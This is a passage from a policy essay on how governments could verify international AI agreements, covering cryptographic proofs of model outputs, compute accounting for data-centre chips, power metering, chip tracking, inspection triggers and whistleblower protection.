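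In principle, a company could attach a proof to each answer, showing that it came from the model with the published fingerprint. Any customer could check the proof, so a country without inspectors or an AI safety institute would benefit too. This has been difficult in practice because a full cryptographic proof for one answer from a large model can take minutes to compute.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts this to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network passes numbers through successive layers, and each number depends on some of those in the layer before. The company commits to the model's weights and to all the intermediate numbers it says it calculated for an answer. The customer then picks a random path from the output back to the input, and the company reveals what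 the customer needs to check the arithmetic at each step.

A customer who checks only one path could miss an error elsewhere, so the proof gives only a probability of catching a false answer. The method also assumes that everyone knows the model's architecture, which frontier developers usually keep secret.

A fingerprint of the weights alone would leave out much of what determines how a service behaves. Companies also add filters and standing instructions to a model, and changing either could make the service more dangerous without altering the weights. The fingerprint should therefore cover these too. But then it would change with every minor update, and repeating a full danger test each time would be impractical. *Silent Updates* proposes a set of behavioural triggers to decide which changes a company must disclose. It also proposes legal protection for outsiders who test a deployed model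 for governance purposes. These testers could look for changes the company had not reported.

Proofs for customers do not help with a model that a company uses only internally, since a foreign government cannot send it questions. For such models, the evidence has to come from the data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes equipment that engineers could add to existing sites. Network taps would capture a record identifying each pass of data through a model, when it happened and on which hardware. Investigators would examine random samples in a facility with no outside connections, repeating the work on several different kinds of computer in case one was compromised. According to the paper, the same evidence could show whether chips were training a model or running one, and whether they ran only approved models.

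### What a successful check gives away

Even a well-designed check reveals something. If it shows only whether a model scored below 50 out of 100, a rival learns little. But if the rival could choose a new threshold each time, it could work out the score to within a point in seven checks. The two governments should therefore fix the threshold beforehand and limit how many times either can run the check.

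The work on minimal disclosure that Daley cites shows that researchers can measure and reduce such leakage, though only in six bounded tasks. He recommends also testing what a rival could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. He also recommends limiting how long monitors keep what they collect.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to attach proofs to commercial AI services and sets out what those proofs would still reveal. Customers would learn when the company updated its model, an upper limit on the model's size and the times of declared outages. They would also see what such services already disclose, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning for each request. The system is designed to hide the total number of requests and how the company distributes them among its machines. A rival government could therefore use the proofs to track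 how often a company changed its model, but not how much business it was doing.

Developers and governments could negotiate over such a list much more easily than over a general promise of confidentiality. A company might agree to reveal its update dates but not the size of its model, and engineers could then try to redesign the proof to keep the size hidden.

### What were the other chips doing?

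A developer could prove everything about a declared model and still train another one in the same data centre. To rule that out, the data centre's owner has to account for how its chips are used, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner logs the chips' work, the verifier confirms the log, and the owner then shows that the unlogged chip time is too short for an undeclared training run.

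For example, a declared training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 14.5 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips working for 145 days. If inspectors count 120,000 chips at the site, the declared run does not account for 20,000 of them.

| Chips | Number | Chip-days in 145 days | Possible operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 100,000 | 14.5 million | 5 × 10^26 |
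| Not yet explained | 20,000 | 2.9 million | 10^26 |

The unexplained chips could have carried out a run at California's threshold, which is ten times the European one. There may be an innocent explanation. If the owner shows that 15,000 of them were used to answer customers' questions and 4,000 were switched off for repair, the remaining 1,000 could have done only 5 × 10^24 operations. To rule out an undeclared run above the European threshold during those 145 days, the verifier would have to account for all but about 2,000 chips, or 98% of the site.

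The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the chips actually performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the declared run would have needed only 80,000 of them. The other 40,000 could then have done 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times as many as before. A verifier therefore has to estimate for itself how efficiently a task could run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

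Power meters provide a partial check. Chips use electricity when they work, and a meter on the building's supply can measure it without revealing code or data. But the energy used per operation depends on the task. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a verifier who only reads the power and checks the declared numerical precision gets a loose worst-case limit on hidden work. Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own hardware narrows the limit by showing how much energy that work needed, but the energy per operation of any hidden work remains unknown. In the example, a 10% error in the estimated energy of the declared run would leave room for about 5 × 10^25 hidden operations, five times the European threshold. Meters are therefore better at detecting a second run of similar size than a much smaller one.

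The owner could also arrange the chips so that they could not do a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text to customers, but groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together. At the speed assumed above, one group would do about 6 × 10^23 operations in 145 days, far below either legal threshold. Inspectors would have to inspect and monitor the cables, but would not need to see any code. This arrangement seems particularly suitable for sites that mainly serve customers, though it would make them less flexible.

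Any of these methods will produce false alarms, because chips break and software makes recording errors. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that monitoring will deter nobody if governments dismiss every discrepancy as a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. The two sides would need to learn beforehand which faults are common and agree on steps for investigating the rest. In the example, the owner might first explain what the 1,000 missing chips were doing, then release sealed records for them, and finally let inspectors see the machines.

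### How would anyone find a site that nobody declared?

All the methods so far require a government to know where the chips are. To look for a hidden data centre, it can start by collecting evidence that doesn't require the other country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to do this: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers.

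Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat, and the IAEA already uses satellite images to evaluate what countries tell it about their nuclear activities. Images cannot show what the computers inside a building are doing, but they can help inspectors decide where to ask questions. Electricity records can also help, for example by showing that a supposed warehouse uses as much power as a small town.

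It is unclear how small a hidden site these methods could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), but cautions that it comes from a single analysis. That analysis indicates that an outsider could detect a site of this size, but does not establish the smallest site that could be detected. The paper also lists active concealment among the subjects that need more study.

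Even a site with 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 in about 290, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. If satellites found the site after three months, a run of 10^25 operations would already be finished, but one of 10^26 would still be under way.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and it may be possible to split one training run across many separate sites. Suppose sales records show that 500,000 chips entered a country, and inspectors count 460,000 at declared sites. The missing 40,000 could do about 2 × 10^26 operations in 145 days. Some will be in warehouses, broken or resold, so the owner would need to show where each one went.

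Sales records omit older stock and chips from factories that keep their output secret, so Wasil and colleagues also propose inspecting chip factories. China is building up its own chip industry, so inspections there would be at least as important as foreign sales data. They would also be among the hardest measures for China to accept while American export restrictions last.

Future chips could report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times would show the farthest it could be from each server. This would reveal less than an inspection does, perhaps only the chip's general region. But someone who stole the chip's private key could fake the reply, so the method needs better security than chips have now.

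#### When inspectors may visit

Inspectors can immediately count chips, install cameras and check that no declared chips leave the building, according to Scher and Thiergart. It is harder to settle who decides whether inspectors should visit a suspicious site that the government has not declared.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let any member request an inspection of any location in another member's territory. An article in AMC Insights (2026) objects that governments have historically not used such rights when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. It proposes that an unusual pattern in electricity or chip-export data should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make an accusation. Inspectors could also visit at a member's request or as part of routine checks on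 the largest sites.

Automatic triggers for inspections would help a small country that was afraid to accuse China or the US. They would do less to make either power admit inspectors, and a poorly chosen trigger could send inspectors to the wrong site, such as an aluminium smelter. The AMC Insights proposal would at least give inspectors several kinds of data to compare before they went.

The draft treaty also requires its technical body to give the US and China everything it receives or produces, so that each can reach its own conclusions. That would prevent the body's officials from hiding a violation, but it conflicts with the idea of telling a rival only what it needs to know. A country with sensitive laboratories would probably prefer a body that could withhold irrelevant details.

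#### People who know

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report an undeclared run. If 500 people know about the run and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that somebody will. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22%. The real probabilities are unknown, and colleagues influence each other, but a large project is harder to keep secret than a small one.

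Money can encourage people to come forward. In the US, whistleblowers who report securities violations can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

Those three people were reporting to an American regulator and were protected by American law. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre to the US, or an American who reported one to China, could be prosecuted for espionage. The draft treaty's commentary points out that the nuclear safeguards rules would not protect an informant from a vengeful government, so protection would depend on that country's own laws. It mentions asylum as a Cold War precedent. The EU's AI Act extends existing protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this does little for someone outside the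 EU.

Regular interviews could make reporting safer. If inspectors speak privately to 100 engineers every year, no engineer has to risk contacting them first, and the employer cannot easily tell who said what. Baker and colleagues also say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Limiting the interviews to questions about undeclared runs would reduce the risk to commercial secrets.

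Intelligence agencies can look for the same information without anyone's consent. But if the US accused China of hiding a data centre, other countries would want to see the evidence, and showing it might expose an agent or a method of interception. Intelligence is therefore often more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving a violation to others.

### What works now, and what needs years

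Researchers broadly agree that methods that rely on people and physical access are closest to ready. Wasil and colleagues consider satellites, customs data and similar tools a valuable starting point because governments have long used them for other agreements. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need relatively little preparation, though they are unsure how well either would work.

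The hardware methods are further from being ready. Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. They said work must start early on several mechanisms, including a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip and can, for example, compare the chip's memory with its declared work. They found one version especially promising because engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers made substantial progress.

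Others are more hopeful. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) looked at five families of possible agreement. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, several of them resemble past agreements about sensitive information and technology with both civilian and military uses. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the equipment for checking AI agreements will work.

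Some of the disagreement is about how fast engineers could develop verification measures in an emergency. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examined three measures for detecting secret training at sites that are only supposed to run existing models: proving how chips use their processing power and memory, frequently wiping that memory, and reproducing outputs very accurately. The post first stated that none was obviously feasible at short notice, then added that, after more thought and discussion, developing them quickly did seem feasible. A treaty deadline should not be based on estimates that can change this easily. A trial at a real data centre, with a skilled team trying to defeat the equipment, would be far better evidence.

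How soon governments need these tools depends on what they want to check. A fingerprint of each tested model needs no new hardware, and friendly countries could add protected tests on today's chips. The US and China could begin by counting chips at a few large sites. Proving that neither had an undeclared run anywhere would be much harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly finds that nobody can be highly confident about a company's overall risk after examining only one of its systems. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home, or what should happen after one caught the other breaking them.

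### What a correct computing record leaves out

A computing threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger over time, because developers find more efficient methods that let them train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a monitor looking only for training runs above 10^26 would miss it. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more computing on each answer, without a new training run.

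Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover more sites and more harmless work, so they would need more inspectors and would see more commercial secrets. Or they could combine the threshold with test results, so that a small run producing an unusually capable model would still require a report. That only works if the developer tests the model and reports the result, since a power meter cannot show that a model has learned to attack hospitals.

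Even a complete and accurate computing record does not show that a model is safe. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model scored below an agreed limit on a test does not show that the limit is the right one. Somebody still has to find out how much real harm a model with that score could do.
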